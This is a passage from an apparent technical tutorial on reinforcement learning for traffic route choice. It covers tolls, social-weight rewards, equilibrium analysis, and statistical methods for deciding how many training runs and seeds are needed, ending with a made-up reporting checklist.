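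Tolls and difference rewards worked about equally well, as expected, because they measure nearly the same thing. Ramos and colleagues write that their method did slightly better on average, but in their results a rival tolling scheme, ∆-tolling, had the highest average, by 0.004 points. Plain Q-learning was far from the optimum on the small Braess networks but within 1.4% of it in Sioux Falls, so the other methods had little room to improve on it there.

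The accompanying proof is less convincing than the experiments. It is meant to show that Q-learners converge to the user equilibrium if their learning and exploration rates both shrink by a fixed percentage each day, and therefore to the system optimum when drivers pay tolls. One step requires every driver to try every route infinitely often, but when exploration decays this quickly, each driver makes only a finite number of random choices.

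#### Drivers who value time and money differently

A toll of 6 changes the behaviour of a driver who watches every coin more than that of one who hardly notices. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each driver a number η between 0 and 1 for the weight on money, so that a trip of f minutes with toll τ feels like

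(1 − η)f + ητ

If everyone pays the marginal-cost toll m, drivers with different values of η rank the routes differently, and the equilibrium moves away from the optimum. The proposed remedy is a personal toll of m/η + f. Substituting this toll for τ gives f + m for every driver, regardless of η.

On the main road at the system optimum, f is 16 and m is 6. A driver with η = 0.25 pays 40 and one with η = 0.75 pays 24, but the trip feels like 22 to both. However, drivers now pay for more than the delay they cause. Everyone on the bypass would pay 22, although they delay nobody. The algorithm can return part of the revenue in equal shares to drivers with the same origin and destination, which leaves their ranking of the routes almost unchanged.

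The personal toll also gives drivers a reason to lie, because it falls as their stated η rises. Every 100 episodes, the algorithm checks whether drivers have chosen the routes that their stated η implies, allowing for exploration, and fines those who have not. This check can only catch drivers whose lie changes their route. A driver whose best route is the same under the true and overstated η could pay less without being noticed.

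In 30 runs per setting, the personal tolls brought average travel time to within 0.2% of the optimum, even when drivers' preferences varied widely. Two earlier methods that ignored those differences left it 2% above the optimum. Without the check, misreporting raised travel times by less than 1%. In *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) instead propose learning the tolls over time, without asking drivers about their preferences.

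### The marginal cost matrix

SUMO provides no formula to differentiate, so the later yield-network study by Psarou and colleagues measured the delays directly, by removing one autonomous vehicle at a time. Each rerun kept everyone else's route and the random seed the same, and the changes in the remaining drivers' travel times filled one column of a table, the marginal cost matrix. Each vehicle's reward was then

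−(own travel time) − w · Σ tanh(delay to driver i)

where w is the social weight and the sum runs either over the other autonomous vehicles or over all other drivers. The conference version of 2026 defines the delay term with the opposite sign in its formula, which would reward vehicles for holding others up. Its algorithm has the sign used here.

This is a difference reward with an adjustable weight, which a true difference reward fixes at 1, and a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) applied to each driver's delay. Tanh is close to its input for small numbers but never exceeds 1, so it stops a single extreme delay from dominating the reward. It also discards most of the information about the length of a delay. In seconds, the unit of the published matrix, a delay of 1.2 counts as 0.83, while delays of 9.6 and 21 both count as 1. The reward therefore penalizes holding up two drivers for two seconds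 each, which counts as 1.93, more than holding up one driver for a minute, which counts as 1. With tanh, the reward mainly measures how many drivers are delayed, and it no longer ranks routes exactly as total travel time does.

Each day of training needs one extra simulation per learning vehicle, so training ten vehicles takes 11 times as much computation. Psarou and colleagues warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, but this applies only to filling in the matrix for every possible joint choice. The yield network has 1,024 joint choices, which need at most 10,240 extra simulations. A city cannot replay a real morning with one car missing, so the vehicles would have to learn these rewards in a simulator or estimate them.

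#### Faster settling at the yield sign

The yield network again had ten learning vehicles and twelve human drivers who always took the short route. Besides MAPPO and independent deep Q-learning (IDQN), the study tested the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to its estimates for routes it has seldom tried and picks the route with the highest total. The table gives average travel times in seconds over the last 100 episodes, after exploration had ended, with w = 200 for the social reward.

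| Algorithm | Own travel time only: vehicles / humans | With delays to all drivers: vehicles / humans |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 / 65.1 | 57.9 / 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 / 64.4 | 57.7 / 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 / 70.3 | 59.2 / 51.7 |

The 22 drivers average 54 to 55 seconds with the social reward, close to the optimum of 53.1. Some combinations came near the optimum after only about 100 episodes. The results were similar when traffic varied at random, and when the vehicles' reward counted only the delays they caused one another. In the earlier study, MAPPO also settled on the short route with a selfish reward, but only after training equivalent to years of commuting, so the social reward mainly helps that algorithm learn faster.

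The made-up yield network from the section on deep learning shows where the speed can come from. In that network, each car on the long route delays every later learner on the short route by 4 seconds, and the last four of ten selfish learners came to prefer the long route. The long route was only one second faster for the seventh learner, but taking it would delay an average of 1.5 later vehicles, for a total of 6 seconds. If the reward counts the delay to others in full, the seventh and eighth learners prefer the short route, and only the last two still prefer the long one. With w = 3, only the tenth does, since nobody leaves after it.

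Higher weights sped up some of the algorithms. UCB needed about 300 episodes to reach the optimum with w = 10, and fewer with w = 100 or 200. MAPPO did not noticeably improve above w = 10, and IDQN needed about 400 episodes at every weight except 0.3, where it did not settle in time.

#### Small changes in Saint-Arnoult

On the Saint-Arnoult network, autonomous vehicles replaced 10 of the 111 drivers and trained with UCB for 300 episodes. The human drivers' total below is the system's total minus the autonomous vehicles' total.

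| Total travel time (s) | Own travel time only | With delays to other vehicles | With delays to all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27,493.9 | 27,494.8 | 27,488.8 |
| Ten autonomous vehicles | 1,855.1 | 1,851.3 | 1,847.9 |
| Human drivers | 25,638.9 | 25,643.5 | 25,641.0 |

The best version cut total travel time across 111 drivers by 5 seconds, or 0.02%, and the experiment needs more repetitions before anyone relies on that difference. The autonomous vehicles saved time while the human drivers lost slightly, which is odd for a reward meant to protect others. Nearly all of the vehicles' savings came from one vehicle, whose trip fell from 400.3 to 393.2 seconds.

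Psarou and colleagues stress that more than half of the vehicles had shorter trips. Six of the ten vehicles did when the reward counted delays to everyone, although one of them saved just 0.03 seconds. Only four did when the reward counted delays to other vehicles.

The low social weight may explain why so little changed. It was 0.3 here, compared with 200 on the yield network, so these vehicles were nearly selfish. If the reward is in seconds, delaying another driver for any length of time reduces a vehicle's reward by no more than adding 0.3 seconds to its own travel time would.

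### Whether the reward preserves equilibria

Psarou and colleagues claim that their reward leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, and argue that if the equilibria changed, the vehicles would be solving a different problem. Their enumeration supports the claim on the yield network, where all ten vehicles taking the short route remained the only equilibrium for the positive weights they tested, up to 100.

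They also prove that, under an assumption they call aligned externality, a vehicle that gives any positive weight w to others' travel time ranks its routes as a selfish one would. Suppose a vehicle switches route, changing its own travel time by δ and the others' total by Δ. The weighted sum it minimizes then changes by δ + wΔ. The assumption is that δ and Δ have the same sign, in which case the sum has that sign too. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption means that whatever helps the driver also helps the others overall. Where that always holds, selfish drivers are not in conflict with the system.

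On the Braess network, if one of 100 drivers in the all-cross equilibrium switches from cross to up, that driver's travel time is still 2, so δ is zero. The second narrow road now carries 99 drivers instead of 100, which shortens each of their trips by 0.01, or 0.99 in total. Any positive social weight therefore makes the driver switch, and all-cross is no longer an equilibrium.

The weight then determines how far the traffic moves. The equilibria below use actual delays without tanh, and the Braess columns treat traffic as continuous.

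| Social weight w | Two-route example: drivers on the main road | Total (min) | Braess network: share on cross | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2,200 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2,040 | 33% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 30 | 2,020 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 15 | 2,065 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 200 | 1 | 2,188 | 0% | 1.50 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the equilibrium moves from the selfish outcome to the system optimum. This is the reward's purpose, and the same study elsewhere predicts outcomes between the two. Above 1, the two-route drivers try so hard to avoid delaying others that they underuse the main road. At 200, the weight that worked so well at the yield sign, only one driver uses that road and almost all of the benefit is lost.

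This problem doesn't show up in the yield network because the user equilibrium and the system optimum are the same there, with all vehicles on the short route. Any state that is both remains an equilibrium for every weight from 0 to 1 if the reward uses actual delays. For these weights, a driver's cost is a weighted average of their own travel time and the total, and no driver can lower either by switching routes. This is not guaranteed for larger weights. The 2026 version reports the experiments but no longer includes the claim about equilibria.

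#### Potential-based shaping

One kind of extra reward does preserve equilibria. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. (It has nothing to do with Rosenthal's.) An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. For a driver who chooses at every junction, Φ could be minus the time still needed to reach the destination on empty roads, with γ = 1. A driver who gets from 12 minutes away to 8 minutes away receives a bonus of 4. By the end of the trip the bonuses add up to 12 on every possible route, so they can't change which route is best. They only tell the driver earlier whether it is making progress.

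In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note that potential-based reward shaping provably leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but requires knowledge of the problem. They combine it with difference rewards, which set a better goal, while the shaping speeds up learning.

In the marginal cost reward, the other drivers' travel times without j don't depend on j's route, so, like these bonuses, they don't affect which route is best for j. The others' actual travel times can affect it, because they depend on the route j takes.

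Shaping does little for drivers who choose one complete route a day. The trip starts and ends at the same places on every route, so every route earns the same bonus. Shaping also preserves the equilibria, so on the Braess network it could at best help selfish drivers reach the inefficient equilibrium sooner.

### Learning how far to share losses

All of these methods require the designer to choose w, and the right value is not always obvious. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets the agents learn it. Each agent divides responsibility for its own loss, such as its travel time, among all the agents in shares that add up to 1. Each agent then tries to reduce the sum of the shares it receives, which might be 90% of its own loss, 30% of a second agent's and 50% of a third's. Redistributing the losses doesn't change their total, so the scheme needs no outside subsidy.

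Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss. It leaves its shares unchanged while its mixed loss is falling and changes them when the loss rises. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current behaviour. If agents can't calculate how their shares affect the loss, they try a small random change to the shares for a while and move them the other way if the loss rises.

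The traffic test for D3C uses a Braess network with four drivers. Every trip takes 65 minutes without the shortcut, but 80 minutes at the selfish equilibrium with it. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary gradient learners converged to 80 minutes, while D3C brought the average close to the optimum. D3C also shortened trips on 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

The travel times fit a network whose narrow roads take 10 minutes for each car on them and whose wide roads take 45 minutes. When all four drivers in that network take the shortcut, a driver who switches to another route loses 5 minutes but saves the other three a total of 30 minutes. A fixed social weight above one sixth would therefore also end the all-shortcut equilibrium.

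The drivers in this test knew far more than commuters do, since they could calculate exactly how everyone's travel times would respond to a change. The credit problem is also mild with only four drivers. If a thousand drivers shared their losses equally, each would learn from the average travel time of all thousand, as the altruistic vehicles in Csömör learned from the average of 200. An agent in D3C can choose which agents take on shares of its loss, but it can't refuse shares of theirs.

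### Why an owner would accept a longer trip

In Saint-Arnoult, four of the ten vehicles had slower trips under the reward that counted everyone, but by at most 1.8 seconds, which few owners would notice. The sacrifice is easier to see in the two-route example, where at the system optimum 70 drivers spend 22 minutes on the bypass while 30 spend 16 minutes on the main road. Drivers who learn from the difference reward would settle into fixed habits, so the same 70 people would take the slower route every day.

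These 70 are no worse off than at the user equilibrium, but an owner compares the social reward with what a selfish vehicle could achieve while the others remain social. On the Braess network, a single vehicle that went back to the crossing route would cut its travel time from 1.5 to 1.01. In the two-route example, a bypass driver who switched would save 5.8 minutes. Owners may all prefer that every vehicle has the social reward, but each may still want to make their own vehicle selfish.

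Tolls charge drivers who deviate from the system optimum, and refunds share out the gain, but both require an authority that can collect money. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025), which Psarou and colleagues cite, proposes that drivers instead take turns on the longer routes. Traffic follows the system optimum every day, and drivers' average travel times even out over a cycle.

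In the two-route example, ten groups of ten drivers could follow a ten-day cycle in which three groups take the main road each day. Over the cycle, each driver would have three trips of 16 minutes and seven of 22, an average of 20.2 minutes. This is 1.8 minutes less than at the user equilibrium. Tolls with a full refund give the same gain, but the cycle requires no payments.

Rotation makes the arrangement fair, but a driver can still save time by using the main road on a bypass day. A driver who did this every time would average about 16.1 minutes if the others kept to the schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore propose the cycles for vehicles that take the route they are given. A fleet operator can make its own cars do this. Independent owners would need some penalty for breaking the schedule, such as losing their turns on the main road, and someone to enforce it.

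## Repeating runs to tell an effect from chance

On the Saint-Arnoult network, total travel time was 5 seconds lower with a social reward than with a selfish one. If the experimenters had trained the selfish vehicles again with different random numbers, that total would have changed, perhaps by more than 5 seconds. To tell whether the reward caused the difference, they have to repeat the training several times with each reward and compare the difference in travel time between the rewards with the variation among runs that use the same reward.

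### What differs between runs

A program's random number generator starts from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same settings and seeds should give the same result. New seeds can change many things at once.

| Source of variation | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Starting estimates | The route each driver prefers on the first day |
| Exploration | Who tries which route on which day |
| Network weights | A deep-learning vehicle's first preferences, and how it applies experience to new situations |
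| Training samples | The stored trips from which a network learns |
| Simulator seed | How each car accelerates and brakes, and so the travel times for the same route choices |
| Drawn demand | Origins, destinations and departure times |
| Choice of vehicles | Which drivers become learners, and which humans remain |

Akman and colleagues' experiment in Csömör drew the origins, destinations and departure times at random, as well as the 377 drivers who became autonomous vehicles. It used the same draw for all six behaviours, which makes them easier to compare but also means that the runs can't show whether selfish vehicles would gain as much with a different 377 drivers.

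More runs on the same draw would not help with that question. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents that learn to solve small grid mazes, tested them on 64 maps. For one type of agent, the uncertainty from having only 64 maps was larger than the audit's target margin of error of 5 points, so no number of seeds could have met the target. In route choice, a drawn population of drivers is like a map, so an experimenter who wants to make claims about a town's traffic in general needs several populations.

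The URB benchmark has one seed for the traffic environment and another for the learning software. Both are 42 by default, so repeating a run without changing either should give the same result.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

All the trips in a single run depend on what the vehicles happened to learn in that run, so they are not independent samples, even if the run contains thousands of episodes and a thousand drivers.

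Suppose the average travel time after training differs between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, and varies from day to day within a run with a standard deviation of 1 minute. With R runs and D test days in each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.5²/R + 1²/(R·D))

The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 test days.

| Runs | Test days per run | Standard error (min) |
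|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.09 |

Even 10,000 test days in a single run would leave the standard error at 0.50 minutes. An experimenter who treated those days as independent would calculate 0.01 minutes, which is fifty times too small.

Adding drivers doesn't solve the problem either, because if too many vehicles have learned to take the main road, everyone on it is late together. On the yield network, for example, Psarou and colleagues report an average of 62.0 seconds for selfish vehicles trained with MAPPO, with a standard deviation of 14.8. They don't specify whether this is the spread among vehicles, days or runs. Ten vehicles make 1,000 trips in 100 test days, and treating these as independent would give a margin of error of only 0.9 seconds. If all the trips came from one run, that margin would apply only to those ten trained vehicles, not to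 MAPPO in general.

Each run still needs some test days. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the scores of individual deep Q-learning agents kept fluctuating late in training, so scoring each run by its last evaluation alone made the runs look more different from one another than averaging several evaluations did. In the example above, though, test days beyond about the first hundred per run hardly reduce the standard error.

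### How many runs

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average over n runs is

average ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier t is larger for small samples, because the experimenter has to estimate s from the same few runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give values of 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. With an infinite number of runs it would be 1.96.

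Akman and colleagues measured the gain from each of the six behaviours in Csömör over three runs. Selfish vehicles shortened their trips by 4.57%, competitive ones by 4.59% and collaborative ones by 4.28%. The paper does not give the spread of these figures. Its only error bars are for human drivers' travel times, and these are wide for two of the four origin-destination pairs. The last two columns of the table below therefore assume a spread.

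| Runs | Margin of error, in standard deviations | Margin if the spread is 0.2 points | Margin if the spread is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

With a spread of 1 point, the gain for selfish vehicles could be from about 2.1% to 7.1%. Even with a spread of 0.2 points, the interval is 4.07% to 5.07%, which includes the results for both other behaviours.

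The study's larger differences are much less likely to be due to chance. Altruistic vehicles lengthened their own trips by 23.06%, a result 27.6 percentage points worse than that of selfish ones. With three runs each and equal standard deviations, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 2.27 standard deviations. A difference of 27.6 points would be significant even if the standard deviation were 12 points.

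To plan an experiment, the experimenter needs to know how many runs would probably detect a difference of a given size. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the number of runs for each of the two rewards is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · s²/Δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, roughly the gap between selfish and collaborative vehicles, requires 7 runs per reward if the spread is 0.2 points and 175 if it is 1 point. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when samples are small, so the 7 should be 9. Detecting the gap of 0.02 points between selfish and competitive vehicles would require about 1,570 runs per reward even with the smaller spread, which isn't worth doing because a difference of 0.02% wouldn't matter to any driver.

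The experimenter can estimate the spread from a pilot, but three runs are too few for this as well. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one measured in three runs. With ten runs, the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times.

### Comparing runs with shared seeds

Using the same seeds for both rewards can often reduce the number of runs needed. If a seed produces heavy traffic under one reward, it may also do so under the other, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared effect.

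| Seed | Gain with selfish reward (%) | Gain with collaborative reward (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 4.58 | 4.28 | 0.30 |

If the experimenter treats these as ten unrelated runs, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.74 to 1.34 points, so the experimenter cannot tell which reward is better. If the experimenter instead uses the five paired differences, the interval is 0.18 to 0.42 points.

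The benefit of pairing runs by seed depends on the correlation ρ between the two rewards' results for the same seed. If both sets of results have the same spread, the number of pairs needed is 1 − ρ times the number of independent runs needed per reward. At a correlation of 0.9, the 175 runs per reward required earlier fall to 18 pairs.

Correlations that high occur in simulations with many learners. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government with and without the option of paying a universal basic income to 100 households. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations for output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one of the government's goals, the paired interval showed that the basic income reduced wealth inequality, but the interval for independent runs included zero. Sharma suggests that learning settled into one of a few tax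 regimes, largely determined by the seed.

Route-choice runs can also settle into a few different states, so pairing could work well there. But when drivers' choices cycle or become chaotic, a tiny initial difference can grow until runs with the same seed are no longer correlated. Pairing then adds no precision, and with few runs it loses some. With three runs per reward, for example, the multiplier t is 2.78 when the experimenter treats the runs as independent and 4.30 for three paired differences. If paired runs are negatively correlated, pairing also makes the estimate itself noisier.

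Two runs that start from the same seed can still end up using different random numbers. Suppose all drivers draw from one sequence, and a driver who explores needs an extra number to pick a route. If the reward or setting in one run leads to a single extra draw, every driver after that gets a different number than in the other run. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the agents and the environment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes a finer method that attaches each draw to an event. In route choice, the program could calculate driver 17's random number for day 300 from the seed, the driver and the day, so that nothing else in the run could change it.

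One simple test for paired results doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the reward makes no difference, each paired difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction that give a total at least as extreme as the observed one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses this test on its training seeds. Three pairs have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Five pairs that all favour the same reward give 0.06, so an experimenter needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

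### Best runs and win rates

The published URB figures come from the best of three runs. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than the mean. The only published result that beat the human baseline was QMIX in Saint-Arnoult, with 3.12 minutes against 3.15, a lead of 1.8 seconds. If the standard deviation across runs is about 2 seconds, an algorithm that is on average no better than the humans would typically show about the same lead in its best run.

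Akman and colleagues also report how often each algorithm won, which is more informative than the best run alone. QMIX beat the baseline in two of its three runs in Saint-Arnoult. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 9% to 99% by the exact method and 21% to 94% by the Wilson method, so QMIX might win almost always or only occasionally.

The evidence for the negative result is much stronger. The other eleven combinations of town and algorithm lost all 33 of their runs, and choosing the best run could only have helped them. With only three runs each, any one combination could still have a true win rate as high as 71%. But 33 losses in a row would be very unlikely if these algorithms often beat the humans.

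Picking the best of several settings inflates the result, just as picking the best run does. If an experimenter tries 50 learning rates once each and the learning rate makes no difference, the best result will still be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing the settings with one set of seeds and measuring performance with new ones. They add that the seed itself should not be tuned.

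Comparing many rewards creates a similar problem. Six behaviours form 15 pairs, and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison adds up to a large risk of at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, it requires about 80% more runs. Experimenters who care about only one or two pairs can avoid most of the extra runs by naming those pairs in advance.

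#### Five seconds in Saint-Arnoult

Psarou and colleagues report a spread in total travel time in Saint-Arnoult of 15.55 seconds with the selfish reward and 0.74 seconds with the reward that counted delays to all drivers, but they do not give the number of runs. If these figures are standard deviations between runs, an experiment would need about 74 runs per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-second difference.

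One unusual run could have produced the whole gain. Suppose two of three selfish runs had the same total and the third was 27 seconds slower. Their standard deviation would be about 15.6 seconds, and the slow run would raise the average by 9 seconds.

The difference between the two spreads may be more interesting than that between the averages. If it persists over more runs, the social reward would make the outcome far more predictable, even if it saved almost no time. The result for the vehicle that gained most is also more convincing than the total, because its trip became about 7 seconds shorter, with spreads of only 1.08 and 0.13 seconds.

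### When the average describes no run

The original version of the yield network, where all 22 drivers could choose either route, had two equilibria. The average trip took 53.1 seconds if everyone used the short route and 65.9 seconds if everyone used the long one. If six of ten training runs ended in the first state and four in the second, the average would be 58.2 seconds, with a 95% interval from 53.5 to 62.9, but no run would have ended within that interval. The average also wouldn't show the 40% chance of ending up in the slow state, which a city would want to know.

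Patterson and colleagues found a case like this when they trained 1,000 deep Q-learning agents to drive a simulated car up a hill. The mean score was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and some around −250.

Rare failures are easy to miss. On another task, about 5% of the agents did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these agents, so an experimenter would usually overestimate the average performance and underestimate the spread. With 30 runs, the chance is still about one in five.

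The interquartile mean, a popular remedy for extreme results, leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a single strange run, but it would also hide a traffic jam that occurred in one training run out of twenty. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for averaging over many different tasks, some of which are trivial or nearly impossible.

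Averages can also hide cycles. In the earlier example with two identical roads and a step size of 5, the share of drivers on the first road alternated between 14% and 86%. If 20 of 40 runs are at 14% on a given day and the other 20 are at 86%, the average is 50% every day, which is the equilibrium. A plot of the average would be flat, although none of the runs settled. If the cycles are less regular and the swings in different runs are unrelated, the average of 40 runs swings about one-sixth as much as a single run.

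Smoothing can also hide cycles within a single run. Akman and colleagues smoothed their Csömör curves over 50 episodes, which would completely remove a two-day alternation. Carissimo and colleagues avoided this problem on the Braess network by measuring the length and shape of the cycles from each run's daily travel times.

Experimenters can prevent most of these mistakes by plotting every run separately, without smoothing, for at least part of the training. They can then count how many runs ended in each equilibrium, how many kept cycling and how many stopped somewhere else. These counts need intervals too. If all ten runs reach the same state, the Wilson interval for the probability that a new run will do so is 72% to 100%. If all 50 of 50 runs reach it, the lower bound rises to 93%.

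Comparing how many runs succeed takes more runs than comparing averages. By the usual formula, detecting a difference between a 60% and a 90% chance of reaching the equilibrium takes about 29 runs per reward. In *Memory or a Clock?*, where each run either learned the task or didn't, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points took 93 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 points took 369.

The equilibrium gap is the most time that any driver could save by switching routes while the others keep theirs. Two runs with the same average travel time can have very different gaps. In the example with the main road and the bypass, the average trip takes 22 minutes both when 60 drivers use the main road and when nobody does, but the gap is zero in the first case and 11.8 minutes in the second. An experimenter should calculate the gap for each run before averaging, because averaging the traffic first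 would give the alternating drivers a gap of zero.

### Guidelines since 2017

Warnings about too few runs began in research on single agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a few splits will look striking by chance. Still, a researcher with only five runs of each algorithm could mistake a difference like this for a real effect. Henderson and colleagues also criticized papers that reported only their best runs.

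Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked out how the number of runs affects the risk of error. Their opening example compares two algorithms that perform equally well. In five runs of each, the algorithms seem to differ, and both statistical tests agree (one gives p = 0.031). When two algorithms perform equally well, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference one time in twenty, even if all its assumptions hold.

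One of their two tests uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the sample average varies. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs enough runs to draw from. With three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval extends from the worst run to the best. If the results are symmetric around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

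Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean in 2021. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty. Comparing averages from five runs per game, without intervals, made a useless change look like an improvement about half the time. This is expected, because one of two equally good algorithms will almost always have the higher average.

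Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) brought this advice to multi-agent learning in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, which reviewed how published studies had evaluated cooperating agents and proposed a standard procedure. A year later, Patterson and colleagues concluded that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when the results are very uneven.

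*What Broke & Why* (2026), a recent collection of practical lessons from training language models, gives similar advice. It assumes a typical spread of 5 percentage points between runs. By the same formula as above, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. These numbers don't carry over to route choice, because the spread depends on the task. On a small network where every run reaches the same equilibrium, five runs might be enough. The 40 runs per setting in the Q-learning experiments on the Braess network are enough to estimate average travel time to within a third of a standard deviation.

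### What the runs cost

Akman and colleagues report that each experiment in Csömör took about 18 hours on one graphics processor. If an experiment is a single run, the study's 18 runs took 324 hours. Detecting a 0.3-point difference between two rewards with 175 runs per reward would take 6,300 hours, or almost nine months, on the same machine. With 18 pairs of runs whose results have a correlation of 0.9, it would take 27 days.

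The study could have used the same 18 runs to compare only the selfish and collaborative rewards. Nine runs of each would probably have been enough to detect a 0.3-point difference if the spread was 0.2 points. Instead, it tested six behaviours with three runs each, which was enough to find the large effects but left the small ones uncertain. That is reasonable for a first exploration.

Repeating runs takes much longer on larger networks. One URB run with QMIX took about 15.5 hours in Saint-Arnoult, 44 in Provins and 152.5 in Ingolstadt. Thirty QMIX runs in Ingolstadt would take 4,575 hours, more than the roughly 4,000 used for all the reported experiments. For a network of that size, researchers may have to limit themselves to a few runs and claim only large effects.

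Researchers can sometimes free up computing time for more repeats. Akman and colleagues also trained QMIX for 20,000 episodes instead of 6,000, and it did no better. Each long run used about as many episodes as three ordinary runs, and those extra runs would have narrowed the uncertainty about QMIX's win rate. Researchers can also test an idea on a small network with known cost functions, where hundreds of runs take little computing time, and use the traffic simulator only for the most important comparison.

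Adding runs until the difference becomes significant raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, because each time the difference is tested, it could appear significant by chance. The experimenter should fix the number of runs after the pilot and report all of them.

### A worked reporting checklist

The following report describes a made-up experiment on the yield network with random traffic. Ten vehicles train with MAPPO among twelve human drivers who always take the short route. The experiment compares a selfish reward with one that also counts delays to others.

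| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Main measure, chosen in advance | Average trip of all 22 drivers over 100 test days, with learning and exploration off |
| Benchmarks | User equilibrium and system optimum, recalculated for random traffic: both 53.5 s, with everyone on the short route |
| What varied between runs | Exploration, network weights, training samples and simulator seed |
| What stayed fixed | Departure times and the choice of the ten vehicles, so the result applies only to this population |
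| Tuning | 20 settings for each reward, on seeds not used again |
| Smallest difference worth detecting | 1 s |
| Pilot | Ten pairs of runs; the differences had a standard deviation of 2 s, so the formula requires 32 pairs |
| Number of runs | 40 new pairs with shared seeds, all included |
| Averages and spread between runs | Selfish 55.0 s (standard deviation 2.3); social 53.6 s (0.8) |
| Paired difference | Social reward faster by 1.4 s, 95% interval 0.7 to 2.1 s |
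| End states | All vehicles on the short route in 28 of 40 selfish runs (55–82%) and 39 of 40 social runs (87% to over 99%) |
| Equilibrium gap, by own travel time | Zero in those 67 runs, 2 to 8 s in the other 13 |
| Plots | All 80 runs as separate, unsmoothed curves |
| Computing time | 420 hours, including the pilot and tuning |
| Published data | Code, settings, seeds and the result of every run |
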